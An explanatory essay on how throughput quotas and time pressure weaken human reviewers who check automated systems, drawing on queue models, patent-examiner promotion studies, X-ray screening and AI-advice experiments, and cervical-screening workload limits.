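# How throughput quotas affect the people who back up automated systems

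## What a human fallback is and how a time target acts on it

A human fallback is the group of people who take the cases an automated system hands over, or who check the system's output before it takes effect. Insurers, hospitals, social networks and software companies all have one. The system is expected to be fast and mostly right, and the people are there to catch its errors. Naito (2026) points out in *Flow-by-Flow*, a theoretical paper on how institutions can keep up with AI output, that rules for high-risk AI and companies' own guidelines commonly assume that the reviewer has enough time to check properly.

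The people in a fallback usually also have a throughput quota, which is a required or expected number of items per hour or day, or a maximum time per item. A dashboard that turns red after six minutes sets a quota even if nobody calls it one. Handle time is the time a worker spends on one item, from opening it to finishing the record. Employers have ordinary reasons for such targets, such as limiting wage costs, serving waiting customers and keeping some workers from dawdling, but they also need to consider separately whether the check still works at the required speed.

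### Three ways to put a person behind a machine

A supermarket self-checkout till stops when the weight in the bagging area does not match the scanned item, and an attendant walks over. The till passes on the cases it cannot settle, and the share of items it passes on is the escalation rate. The attendant's case mix, meaning the proportion of easy and hard items, is harder than the shop's as a whole because the easy items never reach a person. Mistakes the till does not detect never reach the attendant either. For example, if a customer keys in avocados as onions and the weight is plausible, the till does not alert the attendant.

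In a different arrangement, a person approves each output, as when a pharmacist checks every bag that a dispensing robot fills before it goes over the counter. Every error then passes in front of the pharmacist, but in the middle of a very long run of correct bags, which creates a separate problem.

In another arrangement, a manager reads a sample of past conversations, such as forty of last week's chatbot exchanges. The customers already have their answers, so the review delays nobody and corrects few of the errors it finds. Its main use is to show what the chatbot gets wrong. Under time pressure, the manager reads fewer conversations or reads each one less carefully. Real workplaces combine this arrangement with others.

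Two easily confused rates describe what a fallback achieves. The catch rate is the share of the system's errors that people find and correct. The override rate is the share of all the system's outputs that they change, rightly or wrongly. Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong. A reviewer who changes 60 outputs, 40 of which were wrong, has an override rate of 6% and a catch rate of 80%. A colleague who also changes 60, only 10 of which were wrong, has the same override rate but a catch rate of 20%. Anyone can count overrides from the log, but measuring the catch rate also requires knowing about the errors that reviewers missed, which takes special methods such as planting test items in the queue.

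### The capacity condition

Naito writes the basic constraint on any such team as

V × L ≤ C

where V is the number of outputs that need review in a period, L is the reviewer time one output takes at the depth the institution requires, and C is the reviewer time available in that period. Suppose 600 items arrive each day and each needs four minutes. That makes 40 hours of work. Six reviewers with seven hours each supply 42. It fits, just.

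Then volume rises to 900 items. The work now comes to 60 hours and the team still has 42, so it can cover 70% of what the items need. If the employer neither hires nor limits the inflow, something else has to give:

- The queue grows. The team finishes 630 items and leaves 270 for tomorrow, when another 900 arrive.
- The team skips items, and 270 a day go through with no check at all.
- Each item gets less time, two minutes and 48 seconds where it used to get four minutes.

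A throughput quota determines which of these happens. If the target is 22 items an hour, the queue stays flat and every item has a named reviewer, but reviewers make up the whole shortfall by checking less thoroughly. This option also leaves the least trace, because a backlog shows up on a chart, while a hurried approval looks the same in the record as a careful one. The inequality even appears to hold again, because the employer has used a smaller L. Naito's phrase about required depth is meant to rule this out by defining L as the time the item needs, regardless of what the schedule allows.

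An organisation's own error counts can mislead it about the effect of a time target. Suppose that 5% of outputs are wrong, and that reviewers' catch rate falls from 80% to 60% as they get less time per item (these figures are invented). At 600 items a day, reviewers catch 24 of 30 errors and miss 6. At 900 items, they catch 27 of 45 and miss 18. Missed errors have tripled, but the monthly report shows more errors caught. Naito makes the general point that institutions respond only to the errors they detect.

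Adding staff raises C. In Naito's calculation, doubling capacity postpones the overload by 2.6 years if the load grows by 30% a year. This result applies to fields where anyone may submit and volume compounds, such as patent applications or academic papers, but not to a hospital with a steady caseload.

Naito calls the constraint an uncalibrated hypothesis. The uncertainty is mostly in L, the time an item needs, rather than in the multiplication. Perhaps an item needs four minutes, or perhaps reviewers were padding their time and three would do just as well, in which case the quota does no harm. Most disputes about quotas are about L, even when the people involved don't put it that way.

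### What hurry does to a judgement

People tend to make more mistakes when they decide faster. In *The speed-accuracy tradeoff*, a review of the large psychological literature on this pattern, Heitz (2014) describes it in insects, rodents and primates and calls it seemingly inescapable. The usual explanation, set out in *Brain and Behavior in Decision-Making*, is evidence accumulation. A person gathers evidence for each option until one reaches a threshold, then picks that option. Lowering the threshold makes decisions faster but more often wrong, because they rest on less evidence. On this account, a deadline makes reviewers stop gathering evidence sooner but doesn't change their skill.

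*Quantifying the benefits of using decision models with response time and accuracy* explains that people balance speed and accuracy differently, so neither alone measures ability. Anyone who ranks staff by handle time therefore cannot tell from those figures alone whether the fastest reviewer is the best or the least careful.

The trade-off alone does not show how many more errors reviewers miss for each minute a quota removes. Reviewers probably catch the glaring errors in the first minute of a check and few errors in the tenth. A quota that cuts the tenth minute may do negligible harm, while one that leaves no time to open the source document could do a lot. Estimating the effect requires data from real work, and patent examiners offer one of the few good chances to do so because their allotted hours shrink with promotion.

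A fallback's decision also differs from most laboratory choices in that the machine's answer is already on the screen. Accepting it may take one click, while rejecting it often requires a written reason. So when reviewers hurry, their mistakes will probably be mostly approvals of the machine's errors.

### Watching a machine that is usually right

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic statement of the difficulties a human fallback faces. It describes process plants and flight decks where designers had automated whatever they could and left the operator to monitor the automatic system and take over when it failed.

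People are bad at the monitoring. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective watch, for more than about half an hour, on a display where very little happens. Operators also stop monitoring effectively once a system has worked acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a log does not cure this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. (Designers of mandatory tick-boxes, take note.)

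Taking over is difficult for a different reason. An operator needs to understand what the process is doing, and that takes time. Operators of manually controlled plants would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to gain that understanding. Someone who has to act at once acts on minimal information. Today, an agent who receives a case halfway through has to spend part of the handle time reading it before deciding anything, and a tight target reduces the time for reading too. Automation has also taken over the easy parts of the job, which according to Bainbridge can make the hard parts harder. The paper concludes that people are impressive problem solvers without time pressure and less effective with it.

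None of this came from an experiment on quotas, and one result that Bainbridge quotes suggests the opposite. In a 1972 paper, Sinaiko reported that people let the computer do most of the work when loads were light and overrode it much more often when loads were heavy. Overriding more often may not mean catching more errors, but the result is a reason not to assume that busy people always defer to the computer.

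Later researchers named these failures automation bias and automation complacency. Automation bias is following a machine's advice, or its silence, without enough checking, as when a reviewer signs off on a wrong recommendation or misses a problem because no alarm sounded. Automation complacency is checking a usually reliable system less often than its errors warrant. Researchers had mostly studied the two separately until Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed them together and proposed a single model based on attention. Their most important finding for quotas is that complacency occurs under multiple-task load, when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention.

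*Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) describes the flight simulation that produced the first evidence. The participants, who were not pilots, had to track a target, manage fuel and watch for system failures. They detected over 70% of the failures when they monitored the system by hand. When automation took over the monitoring and they kept the other two tasks, they detected a substantially smaller share of the failures it missed. This drop did not occur when supervising the automation was their only task.

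Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, review research showing that both experts and novices become complacent, and that moving the automated display to the centre of the screen did not eliminate this. People attend to the manual work wherever they are looking. They also note Parasuraman and Manzey's concession that favouring the manual work can be rational when the machine is very reliable.

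A reviewer with one item and no time limit is fairly close to the single-task condition. With a quota, the next item starts to compete for attention with the current one. This is a plausible inference, but the simulator participants did not have a queue of insurance claims to review. Removing the quota would not remove the half-hour limit on vigilance, which applies even without any workload. A reviewer with unlimited time will also lose focus while approving one correct output after another.

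### Rewarding the part that can be counted

The reviewer described so far is trying to do the job well. But incentives can lead even someone who could do the job perfectly to put their effort elsewhere. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) analyzes this problem in jobs with more than one dimension. Its everyday example is a teacher whose pay depends on test scores and who therefore stops teaching whatever the test leaves out.

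In the model, a worker splits attention between two equally tiring activities, only one of which the employer can measure. Pay is a fixed sum plus a bonus for measured output. With any bonus, moving attention to the measured activity earns the worker more money for no extra effort, so the unmeasured activity gets no attention. If the job is worthless without the unmeasured activity, the employer gets nothing of value. The model assumes that people like working up to a point, so without a bonus the worker still puts in some effort and is willing to divide it as instructed. Holmstrom and Milgrom's first proposition is therefore that a fixed wage is best for such a job, even if the worker does not mind risk.

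A human fallback is measured on closing items but not on care. Holmstrom and Milgrom would often give measured and unmeasured tasks to different people, but that does not help much when checking an item and closing it are a single act. The remaining option is to measure quality. Holmstrom and Milgrom observe that piece rates are relatively rare in manufacturing, and that firms that use them frequently monitor quality closely as well.

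The all-or-nothing result depends on its assumptions. Real reviewers have consciences, and some missed errors are traced back to the person who missed them. A quota is also not quite a piece rate, because once reviewers reach the target, they earn nothing more by working faster and can use the remaining time to review more carefully. A target that they meet by mid-afternoon is nearly a fixed wage, while one that they barely meet by the end of the shift gives them the full incentive to hurry. Two teams with "a quota" may therefore be in very different situations.

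### A queue that makes checking expensive

*Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) presents a model in which reviewers skip checks even though they are rational, take the harm from errors into account, and are neither tired nor offered a bonus. Tasks arrive at random at a single team with fixed capacity. A machine drafts each one with almost no human effort, and a person decides how long to check the draft. An undetected error can return later as extra work for the same team.

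The reviewer first glances at the draft and estimates the probability π that it contains an error. A vague citation or a missing calculation raises the estimate. Checking for r hours then cuts the remaining risk to πe^(−κr), where κ stands for how effective the checking is; the early minutes remove more risk than the later ones. If an escaped error costs K, and an hour of reviewer time costs θ, the reviewer chooses r to minimise

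θr + Kπe^(−κr).

Setting the derivative to zero produces a threshold,

π* = θ / (κK).

If a draft is below the threshold, even the first minute of checking isn't worth the time, so the reviewer lets it through after only a glance. The reviewer checks a draft above the threshold for ln(π/π*)/κ hours.

The cost θ reflects delay in the queue, not wages. Time spent on one draft delays everything behind it, and the delay grows steeply as the team gets busier. The formula for the average wait contains the factor ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ is utilisation, the share of available working time that arriving work takes up. This factor is 1 at 50% utilisation, 4 at 80% and 19 at 95%. A busier team therefore has a higher θ, which raises the threshold and leads to fewer checks. Fewer checks free some time, which eases the queue, but they also let through more errors, which return as rework. Bartolucci and Vivo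 solve for the value of θ that is consistent with all these effects.

They then compare two workloads with the same number of arriving tasks, one in which most drafts look moderately risky and one in which high-risk drafts are more common. The threshold rises from 10.6% in the first to 32.9% in the second, though the team is far from overloaded in either, with utilisation at 50% and 62%. Their formula and parameter values give the following results for individual drafts.

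| Estimated risk of an error | Ordinary workload: time spent, share of errors caught | Riskier workload: time spent, share of errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19 minutes, 47% | no check, 0% |
| 50% | 46 minutes, 79% | 13 minutes, 34% |
| 80% | 60 minutes, 87% | 27 minutes, 59% |

So a draft with a one-in-five chance of being wrong gets a real check in the first workload but none in the second, which has more bad drafts.

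Bartolucci and Vivo built this model without observing any reviewers, and they chose its numbers to illustrate the mechanism. They treat the team as one pool of attention, with no distinction between junior and senior reviewers. When the equations have more than one solution, Bartolucci and Vivo report the least congested one. They say that θ plausibly rises with load but that this is "not automatic".

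The model doesn't include a quota either, but one would fairly clearly enter as a direct penalty on the reviewer's minutes, so it could raise θ even on a quiet day with nobody waiting. The threshold also depends on K. If an escaped error affects a patient or customer and never comes back to the team, the reviewer may feel only a fraction of the harm, and halving K doubles the threshold.

In this model, skipping checks is right because capacity is short and the reviewer uses it where it saves most. A manager could fairly defend the practice on those grounds if K includes all the harm and the glance is informative. Machine-written text puts the second condition in doubt because, as Bartolucci and Vivo note, such drafts can hide plausible-looking errors that take a lot of effort to detect.

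The explanations also imply different remedies. If reviewers miss errors because the queue or the quota pushes them to spend less time on each item, allowing more time per item should restore the catch rate. More time will help little if they miss errors because they can't stay attentive while checking correct outputs all day. If they are working to raise the count of closed items, they might use the extra time to close more of them. Theory alone cannot establish which explanation dominates in a given workplace, and none of them comes with a measurement from a working review team. The cases are therefore needed to establish whether the catch rate falls under a quota, by how much, and under what conditions.

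## What tighter time limits do on their own: patent examiners and laboratory tests

US patent examiners face a tighter throughput quota with each promotion, so their records show how having less time affects a professional check. Examiners review inventors' applications rather than a machine's output, so automation bias plays no part in the results. Laboratory experiments test the effect of time limits on people who are checking a machine's output.

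### How examiners spend their hours

An applicant files a description of an invention and a list of claims, which define what the patent would cover. The examiner searches the prior art, meaning earlier patents and publications, and compares the claims with it. A claim lacks novelty if a single earlier document already covers the invention. It is obvious if a skilled person would have found the invention an easy step from several documents combined. Obviousness rejections are especially slow to prepare because the examiner must find those documents and then argue that a skilled person would have combined them.

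The law presumes that an application deserves a patent, so an examiner who can't find and write down a reason to refuse has to grant one. A grant needs essentially no justification, while even a vague rejection takes some writing. Approval is therefore the easy option for an examiner who runs out of time, as it is for a reviewer who can accept a machine's answer with one click.

The US Patent and Trademark Office, or USPTO, gives examiners two credits, called counts, for each application and converts these into hours using a schedule. An examiner who completes 72.7 scheduled hours of work in 69 hours of examining scores 105%. The average application gets about 19 hours, which have to cover the reading, the search, the written rejection, the applicant's replies and often an interview with the applicant's attorney. One junior examiner spoke of "essentially fighting for my life" when consultants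 asked examiners about these allowances in 2010.

### Why promotions isolate the effect of time

Senior examiners might grant more patents than junior ones only because lenient examiners stay and get promoted. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman (2017) avoided this problem by comparing each examiner's decisions with those the same examiner made at a lower grade. They collected 1.4 million applications filed from March 2001 and decided by July 2012, and matched them to staff lists covering about 9,000 examiners.

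Each promotion cuts an examiner's hours per application by roughly 10 to 15%. Frakes and Wasserman considered the other changes likely to coincide with a promotion. Supervisors assign applications within a technology group more or less at random, so a promoted examiner doesn't start receiving better inventions. Examiners wait different lengths of time for promotion, so Frakes and Wasserman could separate the effect of a higher grade from that of another year's experience. Examiners also get pay rises within a grade that don't change their hours, and their grant rates don't keep climbing with those pay rises.

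The table shows what happened as examiners rose from grade GS-7 to GS-14. The hours are for compound tools, one of the simplest fields. In artificial intelligence, one of the most complex, the hours fall from 45.1 to 23.4. All changes are in percentage points relative to the same examiner at GS-7.

| Grade | Hours per application | Grant rate | Grant rate, experience held constant | Patents also allowed in both Europe and Japan |
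|---|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 19.7 | – | – | – |
| GS-9 | 17.3 | +3.8 | +2.6 | −2.4 (not significant) |
| GS-11 | 15.3 | +7.7 | +3.3 | −4.8 |
| GS-12 | 13.8 | +11.5 | +4.9 | −5.6 |
| GS-13 | 12.0 | +14.8 | +6.6 | −6.3 |
| GS-13, may sign some decisions alone | 11.0 | +16.8 | +8.4 | −6.5 |
| GS-14 | 10.2 | +18.6 | +10.3 | −7.0 |

When patent examiners had about half the time, their grant rate was 10 to 19 percentage points higher (the average rate was 68%). The estimate depends on how much of the rise one attributes to experience.

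Examiners also searched a little less. On the average patent, the examiner found 55% of the cited prior art and the applicant supplied the rest. The examiner's share was 5 points lower at GS-14 than at GS-7, or 2 points lower with experience held constant. Obviousness rejections, which averaged 45% of all rejections, fell by about 5 points. These changes are modest for a halving of time. However, Frakes and Wasserman call the search measure crude, and their data don't distinguish devastating rejections from those the applicant could easily overcome.

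The last column of the table shows Frakes and Wasserman's test of validity. The European and Japanese offices apply similar standards but spend more on each application, so their decisions give a rough idea of what an American examiner with more time would have done. Both foreign offices had allowed 44% of the 172,103 US patents whose owners had also applied in both places. The rate was 7 percentage points lower for patents granted by examiners at GS-14 than for those granted at GS-7. If average quality falls as more patents are granted, the additional patents must be worse than average. That doesn't prove they are invalid, and nobody knows how many undeserving applications were filed, so the study can't be used to calculate a catch rate.

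Tighter time limits seem to have led examiners to wrongly approve more applications, but not to wrongly reject more. According to a review on the legal-scholarship site Jotwell, applicants were no more likely to appeal against rejections by time-pressed examiners.

The main rival explanation is weaker supervision. At the last two promotions in the table, examiners gain the right to sign decisions without a superior, so they lose oversight as well as time. But grant rates also rise at the four earlier promotions, where the formal oversight rules stay the same. Frakes and Wasserman concede that supervisors may still relax their oversight informally. They reply that an examiner who was merely shirking would have no reason to drop obviousness rejections in particular. This is not very convincing, because a shirker would presumably drop the most laborious task first.

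Their other reply is better. Grant rates jump at a promotion and then drift down while the examiner stays in the grade. By the ninth year at GS-14 they are more than 5 points below where they started. To explain this by supervision, one would have to believe that supervisors relax suddenly at each promotion and then slowly tighten up again. It makes more sense that examiners gradually learn to write good rejections in the time they have, until a promotion takes some of that time away. (Few examiners stay at GS-12 or GS-13 for very long, so the evidence for this drift is strongest at GS-14.)

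### What more time would cost and save

Frakes and Wasserman calculate that if every examiner had GS-7 hours, the office would issue 40,000 to 45,000 fewer patents a year. The extra time may not be worth paying for. In 2001 the law professor Mark Lemley argued that the office was "rationally ignorant". He reasoned that few patents ever matter commercially, so it is cheaper for courts to examine those few closely than for the office to examine every application closely.

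Lemley had to guess the key quantities. Frakes and Wasserman (2019), in *Irrational Ignorance at the Patent Office*, estimated them from the promotion data and from records of later lawsuits. Doubling examination time would add 7.7 million hours a year, at a cost of $660 million. The office would grant 27% fewer patents, where Lemley had assumed 10%, and litigation costs would fall by 44%, where Lemley had again assumed 10%. The savings come to $904 million:

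- $491 million in court cases, after discounting because lawsuits come years later.
- $112 million in challenges before the office's own tribunal.
- $301 million in attorneys' fees during examination.

Without the attorneys' fees, the savings are $603 million, which is less than the cost. More time would lower those fees because hurried examiners go back and forth with applicants more often. Among applications that need fewer than three official letters, an examiner at GS-14 sends 0.56 more per application than the same examiner at GS-7. These extra letters are a measured example of the returning work in Bartolucci and Vivo's queue model. The $904 million leaves out harms that are hard to price, such as invalid patents that keep competitors out of a market. Including them would strengthen the case for more time.

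Extra hours might not undo the damage. *What Litigators Can Teach the Patent Office About Pharmaceutical Patents* (2022) cites the experience with cut-and-paste rejections as a reason to doubt that more time alone would make examiners more thorough. Frakes and Wasserman mostly observed examiners losing time, so an office that gives time back would be assuming that the effect is equally strong in reverse.

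### The examiners' quota since 2019

The USPTO has both loosened and tightened its quota. In October 2019 it gave more time to the examiners who had the least, as it told the Senate Judiciary Committee, and it planned further increases for October 2020. On 1 October 2025 it began requiring examiners to meet 100% of their production goal, up from 95%, according to Datta and Shinbashi (2026). Examiners now get one hour for an interview with the applicant and need a supervisor's approval for a second. In *As USPTO raises production goals, examiners' quality concerns grow*, Robertson (2025) reported in October 2025 that some examiners expected patent quality to slip.

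For an examiner who used to do just enough to meet the old standard, the new one removes about 5% of the time per application, whereas a promotion removes 10 to 15%. If the effect is proportional, that examiner's grant rate would rise by one or two percentage points, based on Frakes and Wasserman's figures. This is a rough extrapolation, and examiners who were already above 100% may not change at all. A rise that small would be easy to miss in the office's annual statistics.

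The backlog is much easier to see. In April 2026 the USPTO (2026) announced that it had issued more first decisions than it had received new applications that year, for the first time in nearly a decade. It was also hiring examiners and giving them AI tools, so the change can't be attributed to the quota alone. Demand may also rise. Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times the previous month's number, and Naito notes that the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting.

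In October 2025 the USPTO began a pilot in which an AI tool searches the prior art before the examiner starts. As described in Morgan Lewis' *USPTO Announces Automated Search Pilot Program* (2025), the tool ranks up to ten relevant documents and the applicant receives the list. The USPTO later extended the pilot to 1 June 2026 and doubled its intake target to 3,200 applications, according to Nixon Peabody's *USPTO extends AI-driven prior art search pilot and waives petition fee* (2026). If examiners come to start from such a list, they will be judging with a machine's suggestions already in front of them, an arrangement that experimenters have tested under time pressure.

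### X-ray bags with five or ten seconds

In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) asked novices to look for guns and knives in X-ray images of bags. They analysed data from 45 people, some of whom had 10 seconds per bag and the others 5. Each image appeared in full for a fifth of a second. After that, participants could see it only through a small window they moved with the mouse, which let the researchers record how much of the bag each person searched.

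Half of the bags contained a weapon. For half of the session, an automated aid first classified each bag with a green or red signal. The aid was right 85% of the time, with eight false alarms and one missed weapon in every 60 bags.

People given 10 seconds per bag found 94.3% of the weapons, and people given 5 seconds found 83.9%. Accuracy on all bags, with and without weapons, fell from 90.4% to 83.7%. The hurried group moved the window faster but still stopped searching sooner when a bag contained no weapon. Unanswered bags counted as safe, so some of the extra misses may have happened because people ran out of time. That scoring rule is a fair model of a workplace where an item goes through unless somebody objects.

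Within each half of the session, 70% of the weapons were in the same quarter of the image. Participants did equally well wherever the weapon was when they had 10 seconds, but with 5 seconds they did 4.8 points worse when it was in another quarter. This suggests that hurried reviewers keep looking where errors usually are and miss more of the unusual ones.

Participants were no more accurate with the aid, judging 86.3% of bags correctly with it and 88.3% without it. Rieger and colleagues also found no evidence that people depended on the aid more under time pressure, since the effect of the time limit didn't differ significantly with and without it. But each participant saw only two bags in which the aid had missed a weapon, so the experiment could hardly measure whether time pressure made people worse at catching such misses.

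### How hurrying can raise accuracy and still ruin the check

Earlier experiments had suggested the opposite. Rice and Keller (2009), whose work Rieger and colleagues discuss, found that extreme time pressure made people rely more on an automated aid, and that this could improve their results. When the aid is better than the person, following it more often helps.

Some invented numbers show how this works. An aid is right 95% of the time, and a person working alone with enough time is right 80% of the time. When the person has the aid, they follow it without thinking on 50% of items and decide independently on the rest, which gives a combined accuracy of 87.5%. Under time pressure, the person's own accuracy drops to 70%, but they follow the aid on 90% of items, so combined accuracy rises to 92.5%.

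But the person can catch the aid's errors only on items they decide independently. If their mistakes are unrelated to the aid's, the catch rate falls from 40% with enough time (half of the items, at 80% accuracy) to 7% under time pressure (a tenth of the items, at 70%). Judged only by combined accuracy, the time limit would look like a success, even though the person has almost stopped catching the aid's errors and the aid alone would have scored 95%.

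Rieger and colleagues suggest that their result differed because their time limit was milder, their aid was only moderately reliable and their task was fairly easy for people. With 10 seconds, participants were more accurate than the aid, so they had good reason not to rely on it. With 5 seconds, their accuracy of 83.7% was slightly below the aid's 85%, so always following it would have helped a little, but they still didn't. Time pressure probably doesn't automatically make people defer to a machine. Whether they defer may depend on how severe the pressure is and on whether they can tell that the machine is better than they are.

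### Advice before and after a person's own judgement

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) tested whether the timing of AI advice matters. Participants chose medicines for sick aliens by applying a list of logical rules to the symptoms. The researchers set the recommendations so that 60% named the best medicine, 20% a second-best one and 20% a wrong one. Some participants saw the recommendation, with a short explanation, before they decided. Others answered first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer.

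Two clocks created time pressure, one for the whole session and one that counted down 60 seconds for each alien. The second clock turned orange, then red, then went into negative numbers. Nothing else happened to people who overran, so this clock worked much like a dashboard that shows a recommended handle time.

In one experiment, 316 people each worked for 20 minutes, either with the clocks or without them. Overreliance in the table is the share of wrong or second-best recommendations that matched the participant's final answer. Participants scored one point for choosing the best medicine and half a point for the second-best.

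| Condition | Overreliance, no clocks | Overreliance, clocks | Seconds per alien, no clocks | Seconds per alien, clocks | Score, no clocks | Score, clocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice before deciding | 41% | 59% | 76 | 41 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Advice after deciding | 36% | 44% | 79 | 55 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| No advice | – | – | 86 | 44 | 0.66 | 0.51 |

When people saw the advice first, the time limits raised overreliance from 41% to 59%. When they saw it afterwards, overreliance rose from 36% to 44%, which Swaroop and colleagues describe as marginal. These figures include some wrong answers that people would have reached without the advice.

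The table shows that, under time limits, people who saw the advice first scored about the same as people who saw it afterwards and took a quarter less time. Swaroop and colleagues therefore say that showing advice first gave the better trade-off between accuracy and time. But the people who saw it first also followed most of the bad recommendations. Showing advice first is a sensible design when the person is there to do the task with help, but it looks like a poor one when the person is there to catch the machine's errors, and a tight quota makes it worse.

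The likely mechanism is anchoring. People start from the first answer they see and adjust away from it, and under time pressure they stop adjusting sooner. Asking for their own answer first removes the anchor, but then they have to do the whole task, which took 14 seconds longer per alien under the time limits. An employer who introduces this safeguard without changing the quota is asking for more work in the same time. The effect of a time limit also depends on which part of the work it shortens. Swaroop and colleagues cite research by Cao and others in which people who had less time to reconsider after seeing the advice usually relied on it less. They presumably kept their own answers, including some that the advice would have corrected.

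An earlier experiment by the same team, with 159 people, gave a mixed result. Each person worked four five-minute shifts, alternately with and without the clocks. Overreliance on advice shown first was 51% without the clocks and 56% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers noticed that people who had worked under the clocks kept working quickly after the clocks were removed, which blurred the comparison. They therefore gave each person only one condition in the larger experiment. Their explanation came after the fact, but the larger experiment supports it. The lasting effect of the clocks also hints that relaxing a quota may not restore careful checking straight away.

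People differed a lot in how they used bad advice, and those who followed it in the first half of a session tended to do so in the second. In an exploratory analysis of people who saw a mixture of formats under time pressure, the half who relied on the AI most scored 55% on hard puzzles when the advice came first and 70% when it came afterwards. For the other half, waiting for the advice added time without improving accuracy. An employer could therefore reserve the slower format for the people and items that need it, although these experiments do not show that this works outside puzzles.

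### Workload when the automation misses something

*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) studied a situation closer to monitoring. In a simulation of air traffic control, 204 students accepted aircraft into a sector, handed them off and watched for pairs on course to come too close. For half of the students, automation resolved these conflicts by itself. For the others, it only highlighted pairs of aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the student had to decide what to do. In both versions, the automation resolved or highlighted 24 of the 30 conflicts and gave no warning of the other six.

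Every three minutes the students rated their workload from 1 to 10. When a student's rating was one point above that student's own average, the odds of resolving a conflict that the automation had missed were lower by a factor of 1.75. The factor was 1.51 for students whose automation acted by itself and 2.02 for those whose automation only highlighted, but this difference was not reliable. Students whose automation acted by itself took about 12 seconds longer than the other group to resolve the conflicts it had missed.

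The students reported how loaded they felt, but nobody imposed a time limit or quota on them, so something else, such as a difficult stretch of traffic, might have caused both the feeling and the missed conflict. The same group's previous study, with 102 students using the automation that acted by itself, found no effect of workload, and several of its other findings failed to replicate in 2025. The newer result fits older research on complacency under multiple tasks, but alone it only modestly supports the idea that busy people catch less.

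### From novices in short sessions to trained staff

Unlike the patent records, experiments like these can show that the time limit caused a difference, because experimenters assign it at random, and exactly which of the machine's errors got past the person, because experimenters know the right answer to every item. An hour with novices is enough to show that time pressure can make people miss more errors or defer more to the machine, and to compare ways of presenting advice.

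Laboratory tests on students are a poor guide to the size of the effect in trained staff. A trained screener recognises a knife faster than a student does, so a 5-second limit that is far too short for a student may be ample for a screener. Novices are also still learning how reliable the machine is. Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, re-analysed experiments in which students judged an aid's reliability after each of 120 to 160 decisions. The students' estimates lagged behind the aid's true reliability and did not fully catch up within the session. Staff who have used a system for a year will have a much firmer opinion of it. They may know exactly where it fails, or they may have stopped checking for failures.

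Errors were also far more common than in most workplaces. Half of the bags held a weapon, and 40% of the alien recommendations were wrong or second-best. People who see a bad recommendation every minute or two are constantly reminded to check, so a quota could have a considerably worse effect on a reviewer who sees only one a week. The advice was also short and easy to verify, either a coloured signal or a medicine with a one-line reason. Checking several paragraphs of fluent text from a language model takes longer, so the same time limit would probably have a worse effect there.

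Quotas also give examiners a much stronger reason to let something through than laboratory participants have. An examiner who works slowly for months gets a bad appraisal, while a slow participant in a one-hour experiment loses at most a small bonus. But examiners have years to adapt, and their grant rates at GS-14 slowly came down after the initial jump, a decline that a one-hour experiment can't record.

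## Cervical cancer screening: a daily limit on slides, before and after automation

Laboratories that screen for cervical cancer have trained staff, a machine that directs their attention, and colleagues who can reread the slides and count the misses. Patent records and student experiments offer these conditions only separately. US law has capped the speed of this work for over thirty years. In two studies, researchers asked working technologists to speed up in steps and recorded what they began to miss.

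In a Pap test, a doctor or nurse takes cells from the cervix, and a laboratory puts them on a glass slide. A cytotechnologist searches the slide under a microscope for abnormal cells. A slide holds many thousands of cells, of which only a few small ones may be abnormal. If the technologist sees nothing wrong, they report the slide as negative, and nobody else looks at it unless it is in the sample the laboratory rechecks. If something looks wrong, a pathologist makes the final diagnosis. Reporting a slide as negative is therefore the easy choice for a technologist, as granting a patent is for a patent examiner.

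Abnormal results come in several grades. Doubtful cells look odd but may be harmless. Low-grade changes often clear up without treatment, while high-grade changes are much more likely to become cancer.

### How the limit of 100 slides came about

In November 1987 the Wall Street Journal published an investigation by Walt Bogdanich into Pap tests that had missed cervical cancer. Birdsong (2012), in *Determining Workload with GYN Cytology Automated Screening Devices*, recalls that some of the laboratories involved had workloads of around 200 slides a day or more. Technologists read every slide by eye, so in an eight-hour day they had less than two and a half minutes for each. According to a summary by IRE, an association of investigative journalists, a Journal article on laboratory "sweatshops" found that about one in four cancers went undetected.

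A bill introduced in California by May 1988 would have limited technologists to 80 slides a day and 19,000 a year, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Pap Smears*. Congress passed a federal law the same year, after several women died following false-negative tests, according to Reason's *A Woman's Worry* (1993). The regulations under that law allow a technologist to read at most 100 slides a day, over no less than eight hours. Within that maximum, the supervisor must set a limit for each technologist based on performance.

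Birdsong says that regulators had no robust data for the number but clearly needed a limit. In the presentation *Cytology Workload Issues*, Gutierrez (2016), an official of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), likewise attributes the number to expert consensus. The limit works out to 4.8 minutes per slide.

Most technologists were probably well below the limit of 100 slides a day. Thompson and Mason surveyed 244 practising cytologists for *How Many Slides?* and found that they averaged 55.4. The law stopped the worst laboratories, but an ordinary one could still legally increase its daily slides per person by about 80%.

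### Twenty-two fields and 200 slides

In 2003 the FDA approved the ThinPrep Imaging System, now made by Hologic. The machine scans each slide, measures features such as the size and staining of the cell nuclei, and picks 22 small areas, called fields of view, for the technologist to examine. If all 22 look normal, the technologist may report the slide as negative without looking at the rest. If anything looks abnormal, the technologist must do a full manual review of the whole slide. The share of slides that get a full review is therefore an escalation rate, and it depends on what the technologist notices in the 22 fields.

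The machine picks fields for the technologist to review but doesn't diagnose anything. If it fails to pick a field that contains abnormal cells, the technologist can catch the error only by looking outside the 22 fields. The FocalPoint GS, a competing system that the FDA approved in 2008, works similarly with 10 fields.

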